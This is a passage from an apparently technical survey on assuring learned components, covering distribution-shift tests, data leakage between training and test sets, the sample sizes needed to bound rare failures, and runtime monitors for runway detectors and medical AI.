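The researchers tested ten kinds of shift. Six added noise to the images or rotated, moved and enlarged them, each at three strengths. Another used adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a network. One removed some or all images of the first class. The remaining two combined altered images with a change in the classes. In most cases the researchers set the affected share at 10%, 50% or 100%, and they drew between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set. They used no more than 1,000 for kernel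 tests because of the computation required.

They compared raw pixels with several kinds of features. Two standard methods, principal component analysis and random projections, each reduced an image to 32 numbers. So did autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. The researchers used both trained and untrained autoencoders. They also used the outputs of an image classifier, either the probability of each class or only the predicted class. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected at the 5% level.

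| Features and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| Classifier trained to tell the sets apart | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Predicted class, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

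KS tests on a classifier's class probabilities, with the Bonferroni correction, did best overall. This is convenient because anyone who has a classifier already has these probabilities. The researchers were surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD despite the correction.

The averages combine very different detection rates for different shifts. With 1,000 images, the best combination detected the strongest rotations and enlargements in 97% of cases, but the missing class in only 40% and weak noise in 10%. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it needed 1,000 images to detect the shift about half the time. A different selection of shifts would have produced different averages and possibly a different best combination.

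### Features that hide a shift

Roschewitz and colleagues later drew test sets of medical images with a different share of sick patients, a different share of women, or images from other scanners. They compared the class probabilities of a diagnostic network with more general image features.

The class probabilities worked best when the share of sick patients changed. But they revealed fewer than 5% of the shifts in patients' sex on chest X-rays, presumably because sex has little effect on how often the network predicts pneumonia. With 250 mammography exams, they revealed 25% of the scanner changes, while MMD on features from any of the trained encoders (the parts of networks that convert images to features) revealed at least 80%. The best encoders were trained on images without labels, and one trained only on ordinary photographs did as well as or better than some trained on medical images.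 But MMD on these general features revealed fewer than half of the changes in the share of sick patients.

Roschewitz and colleagues therefore ran both tests and applied the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind. To identify the cause of a shift, their method estimates the new share of sick patients, resamples the reference images to match it, and tests again. If the general features still differ, the images themselves have changed. With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified 95% of pure changes in the share of sick patients and 85% of mixed shifts. These figures depend on an accurate estimate of that share, which again requires an assumption about the shift.

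*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) ranks the methods differently from "Failing Loudly", based on 130,486 images of the retina. A classifier trained to tell the sets apart did best. After training on 1,000 images from each set, it detected a shift towards lower image quality in 81% of trials with 100 held-out images from each set and in all trials with 500. MMD with a trained kernel detected the shift in only 42% of trials with 500. The researchers had to shrink the images for MMD to save memory, but the classifier still reached 98% on images of the same size. Only the classifier detected a change in patients' sex, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so in 79% of trials.

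KS tests on the component's own outputs need no training data from operation, which is an advantage if the manufacturer does not have thousands of images from the new hospital.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mainly allowed the tests to handle more data and give more specific results. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) approximates MMD with less computation and keeps the shuffling. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used another approximation on 137.5 million rows of data from the online shop Trendyol. Their method converts each row once to a list of random features, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square.

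The researchers first reproduced detection rates from "Failing Loudly" with an average error of 0.03 to 0.05. They then added an artificial outcome column to the shop's data and simulated four kinds of drift. For strong changes, the approximate MMD detected 80.4% of the affected parts of the data, with false alarms in 3.2% of the others. KS tests on each column raised an alarm in every part, changed or not. Some columns behaved like serial numbers, and their values differed between the two samples only because of how the researchers had drawn the samples. Engineers would have the same problem if they included an image's time stamp among its features.

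This result has two limits that matter for safety. The comparison included the outcome column, so the experiment doesn't show that the inputs alone would have revealed the changes. The tests also did not reliably detect changes that affected only 0.29% to 0.57% of rows, even with so much data.

Other methods look for the cause of a difference. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (2025) trains a network to identify which features have changed. Adding the trained network to simple statistical measures raised the F1 score from 0.307 to 0.710, where 1 would mean finding every changed feature and flagging no others. The full method still misses very small changes. Methods for detecting a difference have also improved. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) reports strong results in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set whose creators tried to reproduce the original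 distribution.

### Statistical difference and harm

A more sensitive test also detects more differences that don't matter. With a million images in each set, the 5% threshold for the KS distance is 0.002. A new camera that makes images very slightly brighter could easily push the distance above that threshold without causing any extra errors.

Using statistical tests, Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. The handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. The statistical tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

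On the retinal images, the diagnostic model of Koch and colleagues identified 66% of the patients who needed a referral, among both women and men. A change in the share of women would therefore have little effect on this rate, even if a test detected the change. Across ethnic groups, the rate ranged from 50% to 79%, so a change in their shares could affect it much more, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images.

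Small samples cause the opposite problem, because a test can miss a difference that matters. Suppose a runway detector always fails in dense fog, which is missing from the test images but makes up 1% of the operational ones. The fog raises the operational error rate by up to one percentage point. If it affects one feature and nothing else has changed, the KS distance for that feature is at most about 0.01, far below the significance threshold of 0.061 for 1,000 images in each set. Engineers would need about 37,000 images in each set to detect a distance of 0.01. Counting rare conditions directly or checking each image separately is more effective.

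The size of the distance doesn't show whether a shift is harmful either, because a distance of 0.01 could come from the harmless camera or from the fog. To judge harm, engineers need correct answers for at least some of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new set and measuring the component's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required labels for between one in 100 and one in 1,000 images. Because these are the most unusual images, the result can make a mild shift look worse than it is. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for a loss of accuracy and for the groups and features that account for it. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but it requires labelled data from operation.

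### Pretrained models with undisclosed training data

The comparisons so far assume that the engineers have both data sets. Many developers, however, take a model that another company has pretrained on a large general data set and fine-tune it on a smaller one for their own task. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) notes that few organisations besides large technology companies can afford to train the most general of these models. The developer of a runway detector may therefore have all the runway images used for fine-tuning but none of the images used for pretraining.

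The developer can still compare the fine-tuning images with the test images, and either set with images from operation. The pretrained network's features are suitable for this, because a two-sample test works with any fixed conversion of the inputs, whoever trained it. If the supplier releases a new version of the network, the developer has to convert the reference images again, because the old and new features aren't comparable.

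While the supplier withholds the pretraining data, the developer cannot use a statistical comparison to check whether they contained snow-covered runways, a misleading regularity, or some of the test images. Good results on snowy runways are evidence that the detector can handle snow, but not that the pretraining data included it.

Public summaries of training data only partly fill this gap. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models are expected to publish one. According to the passage quoted by Open Future (2024), it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It can list the main data collections and describe other sources in words. An engineer could obtain a listed public collection and compare it with operational images, but wouldn't know how much of it the supplier had used or what else the training data contained.

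*Transfer learning in medical devices*, a page by the consultancy Johner Institute, reports that some medical device manufacturers use pretrained models without addressing the fact, and sometimes without validating them. The institute considers this a breach of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, under which such a model counts as software of unknown provenance.

Schweighofer and colleagues require a statistical test of performance on independent samples from the application domain. Developers can run this test without knowing what was in the pretraining data. For the runway detector, developers could use images from flights made after the supplier finished training the model. Those images cannot have been in the pretraining data, although earlier pictures of the same runways might have been.

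## What a test score shows about operation

Suppose a runway detector handles 98% of 1,000 test images correctly. This result applies to other images chosen in the same way. It applies to real landings only if the test images represent what the detector will see in operation and the detector hasn't trained on nearly identical images. To show that failures are extremely rare, developers also need far more test cases than they can usually collect.

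### A declared way of drawing test cases

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA audits learned components in three steps, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe. Developers define where the component will work, set minimum performance requirements, and show with a statistical test on independent samples that it meets them. The definition is called a Stochastic Application Domain Definition (SADD) and has three parts:

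1. a description of how the data arise in practice and of the context in which the component will operate
2. the technical requirements for its inputs, such as camera settings, and the details to record with each one
3. a sampling procedure that another organisation could follow to draw independent test cases.

An informed person can use the first two parts to decide whether the component is meant for a particular input, much as they would use an operational design domain (ODD). The sampling procedure determines how much each kind of input counts towards the score.

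Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a component that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts. One type of machine makes these parts at several sites in Austria, and 80% of them are blue and 20% red. If testers pick parts at random, a component that classifies every blue part correctly and every red one incorrectly scores 80%. If they pick equal numbers of blue and red parts, the same component scores 50%. To reach 80% on the equal sample, a component that is perfect on blue parts must also classify 60% of the red ones correctly.

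The random sample estimates how often the component is right on the production line, while the equal sample makes a weakness on red parts easier to see. But a company that paints mostly red parts would be badly misled by the random sample's score if it didn't know how the testers had sampled. If the developers publish a score for each colour, the company can weight the scores by its own mix of colours.

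The same choice arises for a runway detector. A test set with one image from each of 1,000 randomly chosen landings gives most weight to busy airports, while one with ten images from each of 100 airports gives a small airfield as much weight as a major hub.

Readers may interpret the text of an SADD differently. "Clear daylight", for instance, could include or exclude the half hour before sunset. Schweighofer and colleagues settle such questions by asking how an average informed user would understand the text, a standard similar to one in product liability law. Their audits also found more obvious mistakes. Some developers had tested a component only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland although they meant to sell it throughout Europe. Others had used image filters to imitate certain operating conditions instead of collecting images in those conditions.

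### Testing against a required accuracy

Even a properly drawn sample can give a good score by luck. To allow for this, testers can use a binomial test. If the requirement is an accuracy of $a$ and the component is right in $k$ of $n$ cases, the p-value is the probability that a component with an accuracy of exactly $a$ would do at least as well:

$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, a^i (1-a)^{n-i}$$

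The component passes if this is below 5%. Schweighofer and colleagues apply the test to a component with an observed accuracy of 94% and a required accuracy of 90%. The last two columns of the table use the same formula.

| Test cases | Correct | p-value | Lower 95% confidence limit | Correct cases needed to pass | Chance of passing if the true accuracy is 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.117 | 88.5% | 96 | 28% |
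| 200 | 188 | 0.032 | 90.4% | 188 | 58% |

The component fails with 100 cases and passes with 200, although its observed accuracy is the same. Failing the smaller test is weak evidence against it, because a component that really is 94% accurate would fail that test 72% of the time. Such a component would pass a 400-case test about 87% of the time. Developers who expect to exceed a requirement only slightly should therefore calculate the sample size they need before they test. If they test several versions until one passes, they need to correct for multiple tests.

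The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but images from the same landing are not. Suppose 200 images come from 20 landings, and the detector gets either all ten images of a landing right or all ten wrong. Even if it got every landing right, the p-value would be $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12, and the detector would not pass.

### Test data that are too close to the training data

A two-sample test can show that test data differ from operational data, but it does not detect test data that are too similar to the training data. A test set made of copied training images would match the training set perfectly. This data leakage raises the score because the component can reproduce memorised answers. If a detector errs on 10% of new images and 30% of the test images are copies it has memorised, its measured error rate is 7%.

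Images can leak information between training and validation sets without being identical. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the first version of the paper divided the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation. X-rays of the same patient therefore appeared in both sets. If a patient has four X-rays, which is close to the average, and one is in the validation set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^3$, or 99.2%. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the network memorised features of individual patients and used them to predict the diagnosis.

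Rajpurkar and colleagues later divided the data so that no patient appeared in more than one set. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the network then performed worse, but they give no figures. The revision also changed the sizes of the sets, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the leak alone. Leakage doesn't explain the whole result, because the network in the revised version still achieved a higher F1 score than the average of four radiologists (0.435 against 0.387) on 420 X-rays from separate patients.

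The mistake happened again on the same collection. *Large Scale Automated Reading of Frontal and Lateral Chest X-Rays* (2018) points out that Guan and colleagues reported better results than CheXNet's but used a random split that could put X-rays from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Their improvement could come from a better network, from the split, or from both.

Dario and colleagues avoided the same problem by splitting their images by runway. With about 291 images per runway, a random split would almost certainly have put images of every runway in both the training and test sets.

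Splitting data at random can also leak information from later records. If developers randomly divide several years of hospital records, a sepsis alarm trains on some records that are later than those in its test. It can then learn about a new treatment or testing routine earlier than it could in use. Training on older records and testing on the most recent ones avoids this and is closer to how the hospital will use the alarm.

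Preprocessing can leak information even when the split itself is sound. Suppose engineers have records of 100 patients, half of them with sepsis, and 1,000 yes-or-no features that are random coin flips. By chance, the best feature will agree with the diagnosis for about 66 patients. If the engineers choose this feature first and only then set 20 patients aside for testing, it will on average be right for about 66% of those 20. On new patients, it will be right half the time. If they had set the 20 patients aside before choosing, the test would have shown this. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found data sets that developers had preprocessed before splitting, as well as frames from the same video in both the training and the test data.

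An input can also reveal the answer directly. A hospital record might include a transfer to intensive care that took place after a sepsis diagnosis. That field would predict sepsis very well in old records, but it would be empty when the alarm had to detect sepsis in a new patient.

| Source of leakage | How engineers can find it | How they can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Search both sets for identical files and nearly identical images | Remove copies before splitting |
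| Shared patients, runways or videos | Look for the same identifier in both sets, then split by group and see whether the score drops | Assign whole groups to one set |
| Time order | Compare the dates of training and test records | Test on the most recent records |
| Preprocessing | Trace which data each step used, then repeat it with training data only | Split before any step that depends on the data |
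| Inputs that reveal the answer | Look for very strong correlations, train a model on each feature alone, and check when staff recorded each value | Remove anything unknown at the time of prediction |

Methods that show which parts of an input influenced the output can help with images and sound, where single features mean little. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that identifies birds by their calls, trained on recordings in which different species came from different sources. One source compresses its files and another doesn't, so the model can learn the file format instead of the call. A search for duplicates or shared recordings would find nothing wrong. Engineers would have to notice the difference in formats or test the model on recordings from a new source.

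### How many tests a rare failure needs

Some safety requirements allow far fewer failures than one in ten. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the aviation limit for functions such as flight control, which is one failure in a billion hours. Testers can calculate how many tests without a failure would support such a claim. If a component fails with probability $\theta$ on each independent test, it passes $N$ tests in a row with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. To rule out a failure probability of $\theta$ or more with confidence $1-\alpha$, testers need

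$$(1-\theta)^N \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\theta}$$

For a limit of one failure in a billion landings and 99% confidence, $N$ is about 4.6 billion. An airport with 500 landings a day would need about 25,000 years to provide that many. If the limit applies to hours instead of landings, the system must run for 4.6 billion hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously more than 50 years.

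By the same formula, if Dario and colleagues' detector worked on all five validation runways, and these were a random sample, it could still fail on up to 45% of runways at 95% confidence. If it worked on all 79 runways in the test set, the limit would be 3.7%. Neither figure depends on the number of images per runway.

Levy and Perl propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. To show that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by less than $t$, testers need

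$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

The table gives the number for Levy and Perl's example of one in a billion at 99% confidence, assuming that the tests produce no failures. They don't calculate that number themselves.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed by the direct formula | Tests needed by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | about 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | about 2.3 million |
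| 1 in a million | about 4.6 million | about 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | about 2.3 quintillion |

Running the last number of tests would take 73 years at a billion tests per second. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many tests because it holds for any average of values between 0 and 1. It doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could force developers to abandon components that are safe enough.

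The method adds random disturbances, such as glare, to images that the network classifies correctly, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, the method uses that distribution to calculate how often a disturbance would cause an error, rather than just counting failures. It then averages the results over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average.

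This makes small probabilities easier to calculate, but it doesn't provide good evidence for a probability of one in a billion. On a bell curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the mean, while a thousand disturbed images would seldom reach much beyond three, so the calculation relies on the shape of the curve where there are no data. It also leaves out errors on undisturbed images, because it starts only from images that the network gets right. Levy and Perl's example, an emergency braking system, has a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but the method estimates errors per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the two limits could differ by a factor of 36,000. Levy and Perl present the example as a proof of concept and leave tests on a deployed system to future work.

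In the nuclear industry, engineers who observe even one failure correct the software and restart the tests from zero, as Bishop and Povyakalo explain. Correcting a learned component usually means retraining it, which can change its output for any input. If the engineers add the failed cases to the training data, they can no longer use them as independent test cases.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, combine failure-free tests with other evidence, such as the record of an earlier version. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the worst result consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a detector fails in at most 1 of 10,000 landings and has no view on how bad it might otherwise be. Without tests, the assessor can claim only an 81% probability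 that the next 1,000 landings will be free of failures. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the figure rises to 90%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000, at which the detector could pass the tests by luck and still fail later. For a failure-rate limit of one in a billion, 10,000 tests would add very little, and almost all the confidence would have to come from the earlier evidence.

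This calculation also assumes independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives limits for failure-free tests that account for an assessor's doubts about independence.

### When operation differs from the tests

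Even 4.6 billion tests support a claim only about operation that resembles them. Bishop and Povyakalo list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to the direct formula:

- The test cases have the same distribution as the cases in operation.
- The tests are independent.
- The testers can detect every failure.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails.

Every failure of a reactor protection system is fairly easy to detect, because each simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. Failures of a sepsis alarm are harder to detect, since doctors may disagree about a diagnosis. Because a runway simulator sets the runway's position in each image, it could check billions of images automatically. But simulated images may differ from real ones, in which case the tests would not meet the first condition.

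Bishop and Povyakalo replace the first condition with a weaker one. Testers divide the cases into classes that don't overlap, and the failure probability within each class must be the same in testing and in operation, but the share of cases in each class may change. Their formula, given earlier, in effect multiplies the upper limit on the failure rate by the largest importance weight. In the fog example this weight is 8, so 4.6 billion failure-free tests would support a limit of eight failures in a billion instead of one. The limit is most sensitive to errors in the expected shares of rare classes. If testers expect a situation once in a million cases and it occurs once in 10,000, the limit can grow a hundredfold.

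The formula is conservative, but it is a close approximation when the class that determines the limit has many tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, with six tests in the neglected class, it gives a limit of 5.1%, compared with 4.0% from an exact calculation. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives about 0.2% for the same example, which is far too low.

Testers who don't know the shares in operation can still plan for them if they know the largest share $q_{\max}$ that any class could have. Each class then needs

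$$n_i = \frac{q_{\max}}{\theta}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

tests without a failure. With ten classes, none of which exceeds 40% of operation, a limit of one in a thousand at 99% confidence requires about 1,840 tests per class. That makes 18,400 in total, four times as many as when the shares are known.

Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* uses program segments as the classes for ordinary software, and adjusts the reliability bound according to how often each segment runs in the new environment. That works when different inputs take different paths through the code. A typical neural network runs the same code for every image, so the method could not distinguish fog from clear weather.

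Adjusting the shares, like importance weighting, can't account for denser fog or for a condition that the tests left out. If a missing condition occurs in one of every million landings and the detector always fails in it, that condition alone makes the failure rate a thousand times the limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl accept the same restriction for their certificate, which becomes invalid once the operating environment differs materially from the tested one.

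## How runtime monitors check single inputs

A learned component's test score applies only while operation resembles the tests. A runtime monitor checks this during operation by accepting or rejecting each image, patient record or output individually. After a rejection, the system needs a fallback, such as another sensor or a human pilot. Some monitors check the operating conditions, some check the input itself, and others check the signals that the learned component produces while processing the input.

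### Checking the operating conditions by rule

The simplest monitor ignores the image. In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, it checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the six ranges of the landing cone. They assume that a satellite navigation receiver supplies the position and inertial sensors supply the attitude. The limits come directly from the operational design domain (ODD), so the monitor stores nothing from training and has no threshold to tune. It rejects even a clear image if the aircraft's lateral angle is 5°, because that angle is outside the cone.

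Engineers can verify such a rule like ordinary software, and they can estimate how much it helps. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant only for vehicles in Germany. If half of all uses outside the intended scope happen abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, then the check detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all uses outside the scope. This estimate depends on the assumption that half of these uses happen abroad, which may come from expert opinion.

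According to the same paper, there is no reasonable way to give an absolute detection rate for a learned detector, because nobody has a representative collection of out-of-scope inputs. Developers can still measure how often the detector raises false alarms on ordinary data and compare one detector with another.

A rule misses any condition that no sensor measures, such as fog in the runway experiment. It also lets through every error the detector makes within the declared conditions.

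### Measuring simple properties of the image

Fog changes the image, so a monitor may detect it there. For every training image, Dario and colleagues calculate the brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve over a limited range, to each property and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example 1%. At runtime, the monitor calculates the same four properties and rejects the image if any falls outside its limits. It needs to store only these limits.

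If each range leaves out 1% of familiar images, the monitor rejects at most 4% of them, or 3.9% if the properties are independent. The real rate may be higher if the curves fit the data badly.

The four numbers contain little information about what the image shows, so a highway photographed in clear daylight could have ordinary values for all of them. The monitor also checks each property separately, so it accepts a dark image with strong colours if both values occurred in training, even if never in the same image.

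### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

After training on familiar images, an autoencoder usually reconstructs similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error is a warning sign. Inductive conformal anomaly detection provides a way to decide how large is too large. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, use it as follows:

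1. Developers divide the training data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. They train the autoencoder on the proper training set only.
3. They calculate a nonconformity score for each calibration image, such as the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, and store the scores.
4. At runtime, the monitor calculates the same score for the new image and compares it with the stored ones.

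With $n$ calibration scores $\alpha_i$ and a new score $\alpha$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{\left|\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\}\right|}{n}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $p$ is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. With 1,000 calibration images and a threshold of 1%, this happens when nine or fewer stored scores equal or exceed the new one. For an image from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability of an alarm is about 1%, however good the autoencoder is.

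Developers can therefore choose the false alarm rate directly, but the method does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images it will detect. Even a rate of 1% may be too high, because a landing with 100 images would produce one false alarm on average.

To make the decision more robust, Cai and colleagues generate $N$ reconstructions of each input and calculate a p-value $p_k$ for each. They can combine these into a martingale, a quantity that grows large only when many of the p-values are small:

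$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} u\,p_k^{\,u-1}\,du$$

Ten p-values of 0.5 give a combined score of about 0.2, while ten of 0.01 give about 184 million. Combining the p-values reduces the effect of the autoencoder's randomness. But all the reconstructions come from the same image, so their p-values tend to be small together, and a familiar image with one odd detail can still cause a false alarm.

The method detected changes of style much better than new content. Cai and colleagues trained an autoencoder on black-and-white handwritten digits and tested it on digits with coloured backgrounds and on photographs of house numbers. The AUC, here the probability that the method rates an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one, was at least 0.998. For classes missing from the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94.

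Reconstruction errors can also come from details that barely affect the component's output. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) studies a camera network that estimates the distance to an obstacle for emergency braking. The method traces each estimate back through the network to find how much each pixel contributed, and weights the pixel's reconstruction error accordingly. A badly reconstructed tree therefore counts for little if it hardly affects the estimate. But if the network relies on the wrong part of the image, the weighting also focuses the check on that part. In the digit experiments and the others reported with them, a similar weighting changed the AUC by less than 0.03, and lowered it more often than it raised it.

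### Checking relations that held in training

For flight data or patient records, engineers can check relations between the numbers. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) defines a conformance constraint as a condition that nearly all rows of a data set satisfy. The basic kind puts a lower and an upper limit on a weighted sum of the columns. The first four flights in the table are daytime flights from the paper's example, and the last is an overnight flight. All times are in the same time zone.

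| Departure | Arrival | Duration (minutes) | Arrival − departure − duration (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

The last column is close to zero for the daytime flights. The overnight flight breaks the relation because the data contain no arrival date, so its arrival time appears earlier than its departure time.

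Fariha and colleagues set the limits at the mean plus and minus four standard deviations. The four daytime flights have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.6, which gives limits of about −15 and 14. A row that lies a distance $d$ outside the limits gets a violation score of

$$1 - e^{-d/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. One standard deviation outside the limits gives a score of 0.63. The overnight flight is about 390 standard deviations outside, so its score is practically 1. With several constraints, the total is a weighted average of the scores.

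The method finds constraints by using principal component analysis to identify weighted sums that vary as little as possible across the training data. It keeps these low-variance sums, which analysts usually discard. Arrival time alone would make a weak constraint, because it varies so much that almost any value would satisfy it. The search took a few seconds even for data sets with six million rows.

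Fariha and colleagues then trained a linear model on daytime flights to predict delays. Its average error was 18.9 minutes on other daytime flights and 80.5 minutes on overnight ones, while the average violation rose from 0.02% to 27.7%. In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, every flight with a high violation also had a large prediction error. A few flights with large errors had low violations and would have passed the check.

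The constraints can predict errors without using the model, because training can't distinguish between two models that agree on all the training data. For example, one model might use the arrival time, and another might use the departure time plus the duration. Their predictions are nearly the same for every daytime flight, but for the overnight flight the values they use differ by 1,438 minutes. At most one of the models can be right about that flight, and the training data doesn't show which.

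A long daytime flight satisfies the relation and passes, even if all the training flights were short. A monitor that rejects rare values might reject it. A hospital could check blood pressure records in the same way. Mean arterial pressure is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic, so a record that breaks this relation may come from a faulty device.

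The basic method handles only numerical columns and linear relations, so it can miss inputs that break nonlinear relations. It can also raise false alarms when an input breaks a relation that the model doesn't use.

### Using the model's own signals

A network produces intermediate numbers, called features or activations, before its final output. Monitors can compare these numbers, or the output, with the values developers recorded for familiar or correctly handled inputs.

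| Monitor | Stored before deployment | Calculated at runtime | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | A threshold | A score from the network's final outputs | Errors with strong outputs |
| Distance | Features of training inputs, or their mean and spread | Distance from the new features to the stored ones | Errors with ordinary features |
| Boxes | The lowest and highest value of each feature | Whether the new features lie in a box | Errors inside a box, including its empty corners |
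| Disagreement | Several trained networks and a threshold | The difference between their outputs | Errors that the networks share |

Developers usually use held-out data to set the thresholds for confidence, distance and disagreement, for example so that the monitor rejects 5% of correct outputs. A stricter threshold catches more errors but rejects more correct outputs.

**Confidence and energy.** A classifier's last layer gives each class a number $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, and the simplest monitor rejects an input if the largest probability is too low:

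$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An energy monitor uses $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_j$ are the logits, instead of the top softmax probability. Suppose one image has logits of 9, 3 and 1 and another has 6, 0 and −2. Both have a top probability of 99.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy monitor's values are 9.0 and 6.0, and this difference can help it detect unfamiliar inputs if they tend to produce smaller logits.

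Fariha and colleagues warn that such confidence values are poorly calibrated. Object detectors also give no confidence score for an object they miss, because they produce no box for it. During a landing, the system can treat an empty result as a failure because a runway should be in view, but a car can't do the same whenever it detects no pedestrians, since the street may be empty.

**Distances.** Features differ in how much they normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by using the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training features $z$:

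$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a change of 5 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A nearest-neighbour monitor measures the distance from a new input to the closest stored training examples. It can fit training data with a more complicated shape but needs more memory. Virtual-logit matching stores the main directions in which the training features vary and measures how much of a new input's feature vector lies outside them. Like a conformance constraint, it is sensitive to changes in directions where the training data hardly varied.

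**Boxes.** A box monitor is fast because it needs only comparisons at runtime. Dario and colleagues group the logits of correct runway detections and store a box around each group. They leave out wrong detections because Guérin and colleagues found that a few errors can stretch a box. One of the networks in that study misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified stayed at about 68%.

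**Disagreement.** Developers can train several networks and reject an input when their outputs differ too much. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which it runs several times with random parts switched off. Both methods repeat the calculation for each input, which is a problem in a car with little spare processing power. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcut, such as relying on the game engine's roadside texture, and could then agree on the same wrong answer.

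These monitors compare numbers without checking what the numbers represent. Valentin and colleagues propose a more specific check for landing systems. They first identify the internal features that the network's final stage uses and that represent relevant content, such as the runway's structure. The monitor discards a prediction if those features are absent, even if the image looks ordinary and the network's confidence is high.

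### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many of these methods come from research on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but a runtime monitor needs to detect wrong outputs. Suppose 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a network errs on 30% of those and on 5% of the familiar ones. Its overall error rate is 3% + 4.5% = 7.5%. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the errors on unfamiliar inputs, which are 40% of all errors. It would also reject the 7% of inputs that are unfamiliar but correctly handled.

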